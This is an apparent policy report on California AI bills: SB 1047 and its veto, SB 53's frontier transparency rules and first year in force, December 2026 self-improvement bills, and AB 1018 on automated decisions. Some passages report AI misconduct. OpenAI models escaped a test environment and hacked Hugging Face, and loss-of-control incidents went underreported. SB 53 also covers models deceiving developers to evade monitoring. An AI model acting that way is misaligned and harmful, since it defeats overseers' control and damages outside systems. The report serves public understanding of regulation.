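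Wiener accepted the changes and took the bill to the floor. Two Assembly members dropped their own bills after the Senate Appropriations Committee amended them that month. Josh Lowenthal's bill would have fined social media companies for harming children. Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California* reports that the committee's amendments closely followed Meta's recommendations. Lowenthal said the changes had "completely changed" the bill's intent, and shelved it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan withdrew AB 2930, which addressed discrimination by automated decision systems, after the committee limited it to employment.

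### Start-ups, open models and vague duties

Opponents often argued on behalf of start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken the country's lead in AI. In *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, Chamber of Progress objected that the bill would favour large companies by setting stricter rules for building a new model than for adapting an existing one. The privacy committee's staff replied that the duties applied only to models costing more than $100 million in computing power. A company that can spend that much on one model is not a typical start-up, so the supporters had the better argument on direct costs.

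Start-ups could still have suffered indirectly, since many build on models that larger companies release openly. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot control what others do with their copies. The June amendments clarified that a developer had to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled. But it still had to take precautions against harm from versions modified by others, unless they had fine-tuned the model enough to become developers themselves.

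The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection conceded in its analysis that this might be impossible. According to leaked figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). OpenAI said that fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, could begin to change a model's behaviour. That is about one 65-millionth of GPT-4's training data. The bill nevertheless held the original developer responsible for modifications that used up to almost a third of the covered-model threshold for computing power.

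Supporters could reply that developers should not publish a model that anyone can cheaply turn into a weapons adviser. The underlying disagreement was over whether the benefits of open models justify that risk, and better drafting of the bill would not have settled it.

The one drafting change that did matter was a $10 million cost threshold for fine-tuning, added in the final text. Read literally, the bill's definition of a fine-tuned "derivative" covers only copies whose fine-tuning cost more than that, which would leave out the cheap modifications that had worried the committee's staff. This exclusion seems unintended.

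CalChamber's coalition also called the duties "vague and impractical". Fortune (2024) reported that critics, including the AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, thought developers would not know how to comply and would fear liability for what their customers did. But Anthropic complained that the bill was too prescriptive. It would have been hard to amend the bill to satisfy both, because giving companies more flexibility in how to comply would also have left them less certain what a court would accept.

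Chamber of Progress dismissed the bill as based on "science fiction fantasies". Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund told KQED that people did not have to believe in a murderous AI to support it, since hackers or foreign states could use AI to attack infrastructure or design biological weapons. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, also supported the bill, partly for its whistleblower protections, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research institute, another critic, told KQED that legislators were too worried about existential risk and should do more about discrimination.

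### More than 150 opponents

By the end of the session, more than 150 organisations and individuals had opposed the bill. Opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one, according to a Senate analysis cited by Pluribus News. The opponents included AI companies, venture capital firms, members of Congress and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed.

In June, supporters had outnumbered opponents 39 to 19 in the privacy committee's analysis, not counting two organisations that would support the bill if amended and two that opposed it unless amended. The bill had since become narrower, so its contents alone cannot explain the reversal. Most of the change came from new opponents. The somewhat more than 150 later opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one, so there can have been only about 50 supporters, not many more than in June.

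Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which backed the bill, said the venture capital industry had mobilised a network of AI companies. He argued that the opposition looked much larger than it was, citing polls that showed broad public support for AI safety rules. The timing of the opposition fits his account, though many companies may not have heard of the bill before the summer.

The count measures how many people and organisations each side persuaded to register a position, but gives little indication of how much they cared. In the June list of opponents, the Flasher Barricade Association, whose members supply warning equipment for roadworks, counts as much as TechNet. The supporters' list was no better a sample of public opinion, since it included student groups and a number of small AI companies. The committees may also have treated conditional positions differently, so the two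 counts are only roughly comparable.

### Reactions to the amendments

Anthropic was the only prominent company that clearly moved towards the bill. In a second letter, on August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new version was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and that its benefits "likely" outweighed its costs. But the company said it was not certain and did not ask him to sign. It was still concerned about court orders issued before any harm occurred, the agency's power over audits, and the provisions that the committee had left unchanged. Anthropic had also been a less firm opponent than CalChamber from the start, since it had asked for amendments in order to support the bill.

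The amendments did not satisfy the leading opponents. In an August 19 letter to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the bill had become clearer and more flexible, but wrote that "substantial problems" remained. Google, Meta and OpenAI campaigned against the bill. After the veto, CalChamber (2024) thanked Newsom and said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation".

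Anthropic's requests had shaped SB 1047 more visibly than any other company's. But a year later, when Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the frontier model law that followed, it wrote that "prescriptive technical mandates" had "plagued" the earlier bill.

### The floor votes and the veto

The Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate agreed to the changes 30 to 9 the next day, according to an encyclopedia article, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Senate had passed the stricter version 32 to 1 in May, when seven senators did not vote. Almost every senator voted in August. The amendments may have kept some members from defecting, but the number of opponents still rose from one to nine.

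In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he did not rule out a law that applied only in California. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he wrote could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether the system made critical decisions, used sensitive data or operated in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on more evidence about how AI systems were developing.

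In his veto message, Newsom did not mention the cost to the state or object to the bill's fines, audits or standard of care. The Appropriations amendments had mostly changed provisions he did not cite as reasons for the veto, and had left the $100 million cost threshold in place. The bill let the Government Operations Agency update the computing thresholds every year, which partly met his demand for adaptability. But the agency could not lower the cost threshold, so it could not have extended the bill to cheap but dangerous models.

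Newsom's argument about small models also conflicts with the opponents' argument about start-ups. The bill exempted smaller models largely to protect small companies, and a version that covered those models would have drawn more opposition from investors. His argument about high-risk uses was closer to that of CalChamber, which had said the state should regulate applications of AI instead of the technology. Yet AB 2930 would have done that for housing, lending and health care, and KQED reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and nearly 100 companies from other industries lobbied against it.

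Newsom may have had reasons for the veto beyond those he stated. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress opposed the bill. Adam Kovacevich, the head of Chamber of Progress, predicted the veto because he believed Newsom saw the technology industry as "a crown jewel of California's economy". Newsom had also warned in May against overdoing regulation, so he may already have been inclined to veto the bill.

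After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a framework for regulating frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's (2025) analysis of SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener's follow-up bill.

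## SB 53: the frontier model law that passed in 2025

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and lets the state fine them if they don't follow their published plans. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Unlike SB 1047, it does not require developers to take reasonable care, and it creates no new liability for a developer whose model causes harm.

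### What the law requires

A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, the same computing threshold as in SB 1047. If the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties.

The main requirement is to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". It must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does if so, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. The law sets no standard for what the company says on these subjects. A company only has to explain its approach to using independent assessments, although Brookings, a think tank, describes them as a required part of the framework. A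 company can be fined for breaking its published framework, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. It may also change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Every frontier developer that releases a new or substantially modified model must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. They must send confidential summaries of their risk assessments for models used inside the company to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state's disaster agency, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

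SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must come from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the definition excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form.

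Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the OES. If somebody's life is at imminent risk, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, if it results in death or injury
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
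- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it

The whistleblower rules protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this narrow eligibility to late amendments. An engineer on another team who notices a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects people who report illegal conduct, but training a dangerous model may not be illegal.

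Only the attorney general can seek fines, which are capped at $1 million per violation. For a company at the revenue threshold, that is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The law also carries over CalCompute, the public computing cluster from SB 1047, but only as a plan. If the Legislature provides the money, a 14-member consortium will draft a framework for the cluster by January 1, 2027.

### From the July version to the final text

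SB 53 began in early 2025 as a much smaller bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute, which the Senate passed 37 to 0. On June 17, the experts whom Newsom had convened after the veto published their final report, which recommended a policy of "trust, but verify". Companies would design their own precautions, since they know the most about their models, and others would have ways to check them. On July 9, when the bill was already in the Assembly, Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was adding requirements for safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reporting for frontier models, based on the report's recommendations.

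Senator Scott Wiener added the new duties after SB 53 had passed the Senate, and the timing helped him. The duties had to get through one Appropriations committee instead of two, and senators voted on them only at concurrence.

Later that month, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection strengthened the bill by requiring developers to disclose when a model crossed a danger threshold and whether they could shut it down. To spare start-ups, the committee also limited the bill to developers with more than $100 million in revenue. It passed the bill 10 to 0.

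The bill became weaker over the next eight weeks. The table compares the July provisions with the final text of September 5. It draws on policy tracker MultiState's account of the July version, *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for a second hearing on September 11, *SB 53* (2025).

| Subject | July 2025 | Final text |
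|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Revenue of a "large" developer | More than $100 million | More than $500 million |
| Changing which developers are covered | Attorney general, by regulation from 2027 | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured | More than 50 |
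| Safety incidents | Some counted without actual harm | Fewer count without actual harm |
| Risk assessments of internally used models | Public | Confidential summaries to the OES |
| False statements about risk | Banned | Banned unless reasonable and made in good faith |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Included | Removed |
| New local rules on frontier models | Allowed | Barred |

Halving the casualty figure widened the definition of catastrophic risk, so not every change favoured the companies. But the July definition also counted a "scheme, or course of conduct", while the final one covers only single incidents.

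The Assembly Appropriations Committee released the bill on August 29, and legislators amended it again on the floor on September 5. Staff listed thirteen changes made since the July hearing, but neither the privacy committee's analysis nor the floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), shows which were made in committee and which on the floor. CalChamber and two technology associations described the $500 million threshold as part of the September 5 amendments, so it was probably added on the floor. The stage at which the audit and fine provisions changed is unclear from the two analyses.

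The September hearing at least gave the public an explanation of the changes, two days before the Legislature passed the bill. The privacy committee's staff cautioned that some organisations might not have had time to update their positions, so the committee's list of supporters and opponents may reflect positions on an earlier version.

The state's costs explain little of the narrowing. Appropriations staff expected the OES to need perhaps a few million dollars a year, and the Department of Technology to need hundreds of thousands for its yearly advice. The Government Operations Agency put the CalCompute plan at $2.5 million in total. These figures are for the narrowed bill, so they can't be used to work out what the narrowing saved. But developers would have paid for their own audits, a lower maximum fine saves the state nothing, and moving the power to revise the thresholds away from the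 attorney general mostly gave the work to another department.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the trade groups

In August 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Christopher Lehane, wrote to Newsom about state AI rules without naming SB 53. He asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or had a safety agreement with a relevant US federal agency. OpenAI had announced that it would sign the code and already had a safety agreement with a federal agency.

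Lehane had a reasonable argument about expertise, since some tests need classified information that a state agency doesn't have. But a company can sign a code and then break it, and California would have had no way to enforce the code. The final law grants a much smaller version of the request. The OES may accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of California's if the federal rule is about as strict or stricter, but a company doesn't get an exemption for signing the European code.

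Anthropic endorsed the bill in September. In a letter reproduced in the floor analysis, it argued that the bill would legally require what leading developers already did voluntarily, and that without it, competition could tempt them to cut back their safety programmes. This is a good argument for the law, and it also suited Anthropic, which already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models.

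CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet took an "oppose unless amended" position in a joint letter. They objected that the bill's requirements depended on a developer's size, arguing that a small company could also build a dangerous model and citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. The governor's experts had also cautioned against thresholds based on developer size. The groups wanted 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, more flexible deadlines for incident reports, and a clear statement that developers were not responsible for models that others had substantially modified. They considered a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error.

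The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* also lists OpenAI as an opponent and reports that the business groups and OpenAI wanted a national policy instead.

### Why the audits disappeared

Wiener presented SB 53 as based on the advice of the governor's own experts. But Winshell (2025) writes in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law and led to the loss of safety and liability provisions.

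Wiener's account explains the bill's general design. The July version already left out liability for harm, so nobody had to lobby to remove it. Wiener had presumably concluded from the veto that Newsom would be more likely to sign a disclosure bill, and the experts' report gave him a version that Newsom would find awkward to reject.

The report's recommendations do not explain the later cuts. The experts favoured independent checks on companies' claims, and outside audits were the bill's most direct way of providing them. Lawmakers also kept a revenue threshold despite the experts' warning, then raised it fivefold. The privacy committee's staff wrote that the changes were made "to address opposition concerns".

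Lobbying is an incomplete explanation too. The trade groups did not get their 60-day correction period, and a higher revenue threshold was nearly the opposite of what their letter requested. They still opposed the bill after all thirteen changes. Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told CalMatters that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments. Companies may have taken their objections to that office instead of the committee, and those conversations don't produce position letters.

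Most likely, opponents supplied the objections and the possibility of a second veto made them hard to refuse. The audits were an obvious concession because they would not start until 2030, so dropping them changed nothing for the first four years. Newsom might have signed the bill with the audits in it. He signed bills on independent audits in September 2026, as *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports, but by then AI models had broken into other companies' systems and the politics had changed.

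### The first year in force

The first public accusation came within six weeks, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards promised in OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI replied that it was in compliance. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

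In September 2026, the same group made the simpler complaint that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The law was written to catch this kind of failure, which outsiders can detect by comparing a company's promises with what it has published.

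The law was less useful in its most serious test. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 AI agents took part over two and a half days, according to a complaint the state later filed. Yet the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

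The law's definitions didn't cover the hack because, although OpenAI had lost control of its models, no one was reported killed or injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's office had given "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what developers would have to report. Amendments later that summer limited some categories of incident to those that caused actual harm. The analyses don't specify which categories, so the July text might not have covered the hack either, but the change made such a gap more likely.

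Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047, which looks stronger on this point. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but it changed its position within weeks of the hack. In August 2026, it said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

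Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the hack that month and subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on November 16, alleging that it had endangered the public and misled people about safety. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI had disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, then admitted to investigators that there were more than 80. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major lab had identified.

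Bonta brought the case under older laws. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) names the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance as the grounds, and neither Xinhua nor Boone mentions a claim under SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. But the state can also seek court orders and the surrender of profits, and it doesn't have to prove that anyone died. SB 53 does ban misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the good-faith exception added in 2025 may have made that ban less attractive.

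The state had announced no penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026, but that doesn't mean companies have ignored the law. The OES sends the Legislature its first anonymised summary of incident reports in January 2027, and until then outsiders can't tell how many reports it has received.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls the law a critical first step. It recommends that California get more information about serious incidents, expand its capacity for independent evaluation, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. Some of the report's writers have a stake in the law's approach. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, for example, helped lead Newsom's expert group and has since joined Anthropic. But lawmakers elsewhere seem to agree that the approach is worth copying. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating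 the Frontier* (2026) counts New York and Illinois as the other states with frontier laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The frontier bills of December 2026

Leathley (2026) reports in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* that California legislators questioned AI executives at a hearing in October 2026 and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards. Legislators introduced the first bills on Monday, December 7, the opening day of the new session. Early news reports gave no bill numbers.

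Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act targets "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build more capable successors. His office announced the bill on December 4, three days before he could introduce it. Its sponsors are Bonta and two groups that also sponsored SB 53, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would cap the share of computing power a company could use for self-improving AI. Companies would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others, and the OES would adjust both limits every quarter. Developers would publish monthly figures on how much computing power they used for safety and for new capabilities, and independent evaluators would check them. Becker said the rules would apply to the five fastest-moving labs, which he did not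 name.

A second article, Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), describes weaker powers, under which the OES could impose limits only after certain findings that AI was advancing dangerously fast. The difference is large because a cap that applies from the first day does not depend on an agency's willingness to confront OpenAI or Google.

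Senator Jerry McNerney, who authored the No Robo Bosses Act, introduced a bill that would temporarily halt the development of self-improving AI. Another of his bills would require continuous human oversight of AI development by outside evaluators. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the package also includes safety standards and emergency shutdown plans.

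These proposals go well beyond SB 53, which did not require developers to stop or slow down. They also have to pass both Appropriations committees, starting with the Senate's. Becker's bill will almost certainly go on the suspense file, even if fees on the companies would cover the state's costs. Staff thought the OES might need millions of dollars a year to handle reports under SB 53. Becker's bill would also have the OES limit computing at five of the world's most valuable companies. He said the cost of independent evaluation was still being worked out.

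Bonta's sponsorship may help with the cost estimate, since his department will supply the enforcement figures and has a reason to keep them low. The OES reports to the governor, and its figures will probably be larger. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor's administration will supply the OES figures, and his successor will decide whether to sign any bill the committees release.

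## California's automated decision bills: AB 2930, AB 1018 and the workplace bills

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked for rules that took account of high-risk uses of AI. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan had carried such a bill, AB 2930, that summer. It would have required companies to assess software for bias before using it to help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan or medical care, and to tell people when they used it. In August 2024 the Senate Appropriations Committee limited the bill to employment, and Bauer-Kahan withdrew it.

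She tried again in February 2025 with AB 1018. EPIC (2025), a privacy group that supported the bill, noted that it built on her earlier ones and resembled Colorado's AI Act. By August 2026, amendments had removed the testing provisions from AB 1018, and the session ended without a final vote on it. Senator Jerry McNerney had more success with narrower bills on software that disciplines or fires workers. Newsom vetoed the first, SB 7, in 2025 but signed the second, SB 947, in 2026.

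### What AB 1018 would have required

AB 1018 covered software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace a person's judgement. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), a staff analysis of the July 2025 version, lists fifteen fields in which the bill covered such decisions. They included jobs, housing, lending, insurance and health care, as well as school discipline, elections, private arbitration, and bail and sentencing.

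The main duty would have fallen on developers. Before releasing a system, and every year afterwards, a developer would have had to evaluate its accuracy and record whether it would treat protected groups differently or affect them differently. A hiring tool treats women differently if it marks them down for their sex, and it may affect them more if it marks down people with career gaps, even without considering sex. The developer would also have had to document whether any such difference was necessary and whether it had considered alternatives. Outside audits would have started in 2030.

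The bill required organisations using the software, which it called deployers, to notify people before and after a decision, let them correct mistakes in their data, and offer an appeal. Public authorities could seek penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The Assembly passed the bill 50 to 16 in June 2025.

### Who opposed AB 1018

The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025) lists 57 supporters and 85 opponents as of September 8, 2025. The sponsors were SEIU California, a large union of service workers, and TechEquity Action. Other unions and civil rights, tenants', consumer and privacy groups joined them. The opponents came from many more industries than those that sell AI:

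| Type of opponent | Examples |
|---|---|
| General business | CalChamber, California Retailers Association, 12 local chambers of commerce |
| Technology | TechNet, CCIA, Chamber of Progress, American Innovators Network |
| Finance and insurance | California Bankers Association, California Credit Union League, Mortgage Bankers Association |
| Health care | California Hospital Association, California Medical Association, Kaiser Permanente, Sutter Health |
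| Recruitment and personnel | American Staffing Association, Society for Human Resource Management |
| Public bodies and officials | Judicial Council, University of California, Los Angeles County, the association of county clerks and election officials |
| Education testing | College Board |

The total somewhat overstates the opposition because one group appears twice, as "Internet Works" and "Internet.works", and most of the local chambers are from the Sacramento area. But the opponents were varied, and legislators who would discount a complaint from a software company might listen to a hospital or a judge.

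Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all lobbied against AB 2930, but none of them is on this list. The list does include some trade groups funded by technology companies, including the Connected Commerce Council, the organisation behind the petition against the 2025 browser privacy bill.

### The objections and the replies

CalChamber's main complaint was that the bill was too broad. In a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee, CalChamber (2025) and its allies argued that the bill failed to focus on high-risk systems and would regulate low-risk software already in use at businesses of every size. The State Water Board also told Appropriations staff that the definition could cover Excel workbooks. The July text already excluded calculators and databases, and a later amendment excluded spreadsheets too, so better drafting could address part of this objection. But CalChamber also objected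 to the number of industries covered, and Bauer-Kahan could not reduce that number without giving up the idea of one rule for all important decisions.

Banks and credit unions said the law already forbids discrimination in lending and requires lenders to explain why they refuse credit. The bill's sponsors replied by citing lending models that were twice as likely to reject Black applicants as white applicants with the same financial profile, and health care software that underestimated how much care Black patients needed. If those findings are right, a ban on discrimination is not enough, because a rejected applicant sees only one decision and cannot tell how the software treated everyone else. Testing was meant to provide that information.

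The lenders had a stronger case against appeals. They said mortgage companies had not regularly assessed applications by hand for nearly three decades, so they had no practical manual process for handling appeals. The Legislature could have required one, but borrowers would probably have paid for it. In September 2025, amendments exempted developers covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law, from the bill's duties for developers when their software was for financial services. The bill still required lenders to offer corrections and appeals.

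A coalition of doctors, hospitals, insurers and drug researchers warned that compliance costs would be passed on to patients and that the bill would worsen health disparities. Although the bill was meant to find bias, it could worsen disparities if clinics in poor areas gave up useful software because they could not afford the paperwork. OCHIN, one of the bill's opponents, supplies record systems to such clinics. The sponsors could answer that software that underestimates some patients' needs is not useful to those patients.

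Business groups also feared lawsuits and differing state rules, especially for small firms. The concern about lawsuits was easier to answer, because the bill left enforcement to public authorities and specified what courts should consider when setting a penalty. But companies operating in both Colorado and California would have faced two sets of rules.

### The Judicial Council's cost estimate

On August 19, 2025, the Judicial Council wrote to Anna Caballero, who then chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee. Its letter, *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan), as amended July 17, 2025* (2025), took an "oppose unless amended" position and asked for an exemption for software used by the courts. It described three kinds of tool at risk:

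- pretrial assessments, which judges use when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial
- tools that estimate whether sex offenders and violent felons will reoffend, some of which state law requires courts to consider
- MyCitations, a website where drivers who can't afford a traffic fine can ask for a reduction

The council estimated that complying with the bill would cost $200 million to $300 million a year, and that the alternative, giving up the software and doing the work by hand, would cost $120 million to more than $200 million a year.

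For its first estimate, the council assumed a five-year project, with the first year spent identifying the tools the bill covered and trying to write auditing standards for each. It also assumed new staff at the council and in the trial courts, changes by several software suppliers, and moving every trial court onto one data system, a big computing project that would have benefits apart from the bill. The council did not say how much of the total came from the data system move, or how many tools, employees or decisions it had counted, so legislators could not check the figure from the letter.

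The second estimate assumed that the tools' developers would not comply. This was reasonable, since many are universities, nonprofits or governments with little to gain from meeting a California rule. But the courts could have done some of the testing themselves. State law already requires validation of pretrial tools at least every three years, and the council publishes yearly figures on their accuracy by race and gender. The council cited this work to show that the tools needed no further regulation, but it also shows that the courts were already doing part of what AB 1018 required, although the notices and appeals would have been new.

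The state might not have spent the second sum either. The council acknowledged that courts do not receive funding according to their workload. Without extra money, there would have been delays, including longer waits in jail. That harm would have been serious, but a budget committee could offset it by finding $120 million elsewhere only if it gave the money to the courts.

Other public bodies gave Appropriations staff very different figures:

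| Public body | Estimated cost of AB 1018 |
|---|---|
| Judicial Council | Likely hundreds of millions of dollars a year |
| Counties and other local agencies | Possibly hundreds of millions a year |
| University of California's health system | $42 million once, and about $24 million a year |
| Health and Human Services Agency | Low millions to low tens of millions a year |
| State Water Board | Likely millions a year |
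| State Controller | About $1.4 million a year at first, then $761,000 |
| Department of Justice | Up to $2.5 million |
| Civil Rights Department | About $2.2 million in the first year, then $2.1 million |
| Labor Commissioner | Possibly millions a year |
| Department of Corrections | Nothing immediately |

The Department of Corrections and the Judicial Council interpreted the bill's definition of an automated decision system differently. Corrections said it used nothing that it considered such a system, although it uses Static-99R, a risk assessment for sex offenders that the Judicial Council listed among the tools courts could lose. Corrections also warned that its costs could be significant if the bill turned out to cover it.

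CalMatters found that the cost estimates also conflicted with a May 2025 conclusion by the state's Department of Technology that no state agency used high-risk automated decision systems. The department's definition may have been narrower, and its survey of state agencies would not necessarily have included courts or counties. But officials also have more reason to report these systems in a cost estimate, because their agency may have to absorb any cost they leave out, than in a survey, where reporting risky software invites criticism.

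The Department of Justice and the Civil Rights Department together expected to need less than $5 million a year to enforce the bill, and the Labor Commissioner perhaps a few million more. Almost everything else in the estimate was the cost of public bodies following the same rules as companies. Exempting public bodies would have removed most of the fiscal objection, but it would also have removed the protection for people whose bail, benefits or public jobs depended on software.

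The committee released the bill anyway, 5 to 2, on August 29. It seems to have made no amendments, since the July text was still current when the bill reached the Senate floor. AB 1018 would have been an obvious bill to hold if the committee decided suspense file bills on cost alone.

### How the estimate helped private opponents

CalChamber put the public bodies' figures at the top of its "floor alert", a one-page appeal that lobbying groups send to legislators before a vote. Its heading put the cost to the state in the hundreds of millions of dollars and the cost to businesses in the billions. CalChamber then broke down the state's share, naming the Judicial Council among the bodies that would have to pay.

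The alert also said that the university's health system, the Controller, the Department of Justice and the Civil Rights Department alone would spend "nearly $80 million." All the figures those four supplied add up to about $76 million, but that sum mixes one-time and yearly costs and counts some departments' costs for two or three years. Their continuing costs come to less than $30 million a year.

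CalChamber did not need to coordinate with the Judicial Council to benefit from its cost estimate. The council wanted an exemption for the courts and reported a large cost to support its request. Committee staff included a cost for the courts in an official analysis. CalChamber, which wanted the whole bill to fail, could then quote a source that had no profits to protect. An exemption for the courts might have satisfied the council, but it would not have helped a bank or a staffing agency. Until the courts were exempted, every opponent could cite their estimated cost.

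On September 5, amendments excluded some generative AI systems, added other exemptions and shortened the period for keeping records. Four days later, the Senate's floor analysis reprinted the August estimates unchanged. Some were probably out of date by then, because the Health and Human Services Agency had based part of its estimate on the spread of generative AI, and the Department of Finance had worried about a generative AI pilot that helps its staff analyse bills.

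The Judicial Council of California's *Senate Floor Alert* (2025), reissued on September 10 and 12, repeated the council's cost totals and its opposition, so the September amendments had not satisfied it. Later amendments went much further, and by August 2026 AB 1018 no longer covered bail, sentencing or penalties imposed by government. That probably excluded the three kinds of tool in the council's letter. Because the bill had already cleared the Appropriations Committee, it went straight back to the Senate floor. The estimate of $200 million to $300 million remained its best-known cost figure, even though the bill had largely stopped applying to the courts' work.

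### How AB 1018 ended

On September 12, 2025, the day before adjournment, Bauer-Kahan postponed the Senate vote on AB 1018, making it a two-year bill. Her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025) described the delay as a pause to get the bill right and said the bill had strong support in both chambers. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) attributed the delay partly to industry concerns. Bauer-Kahan probably doubted that she had either the 21 Senate votes she needed or the governor's signature, since an author who is sure of both rarely waits a year.

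The bill came back on August 21, 2026, ten days before the session's deadline for passing bills. The Orange County Business Council, which still opposed it, reports in *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated after spending the 2025 session* (2026) that the amendments removed the impact assessments and outside audits. Developers now mainly had to give their customers instructions and technical information. Several rights of people affected by a decision applied only after an "adverse outcome", such as a refusal or much worse terms, and organisations had 30 days instead of five to send certain notices.

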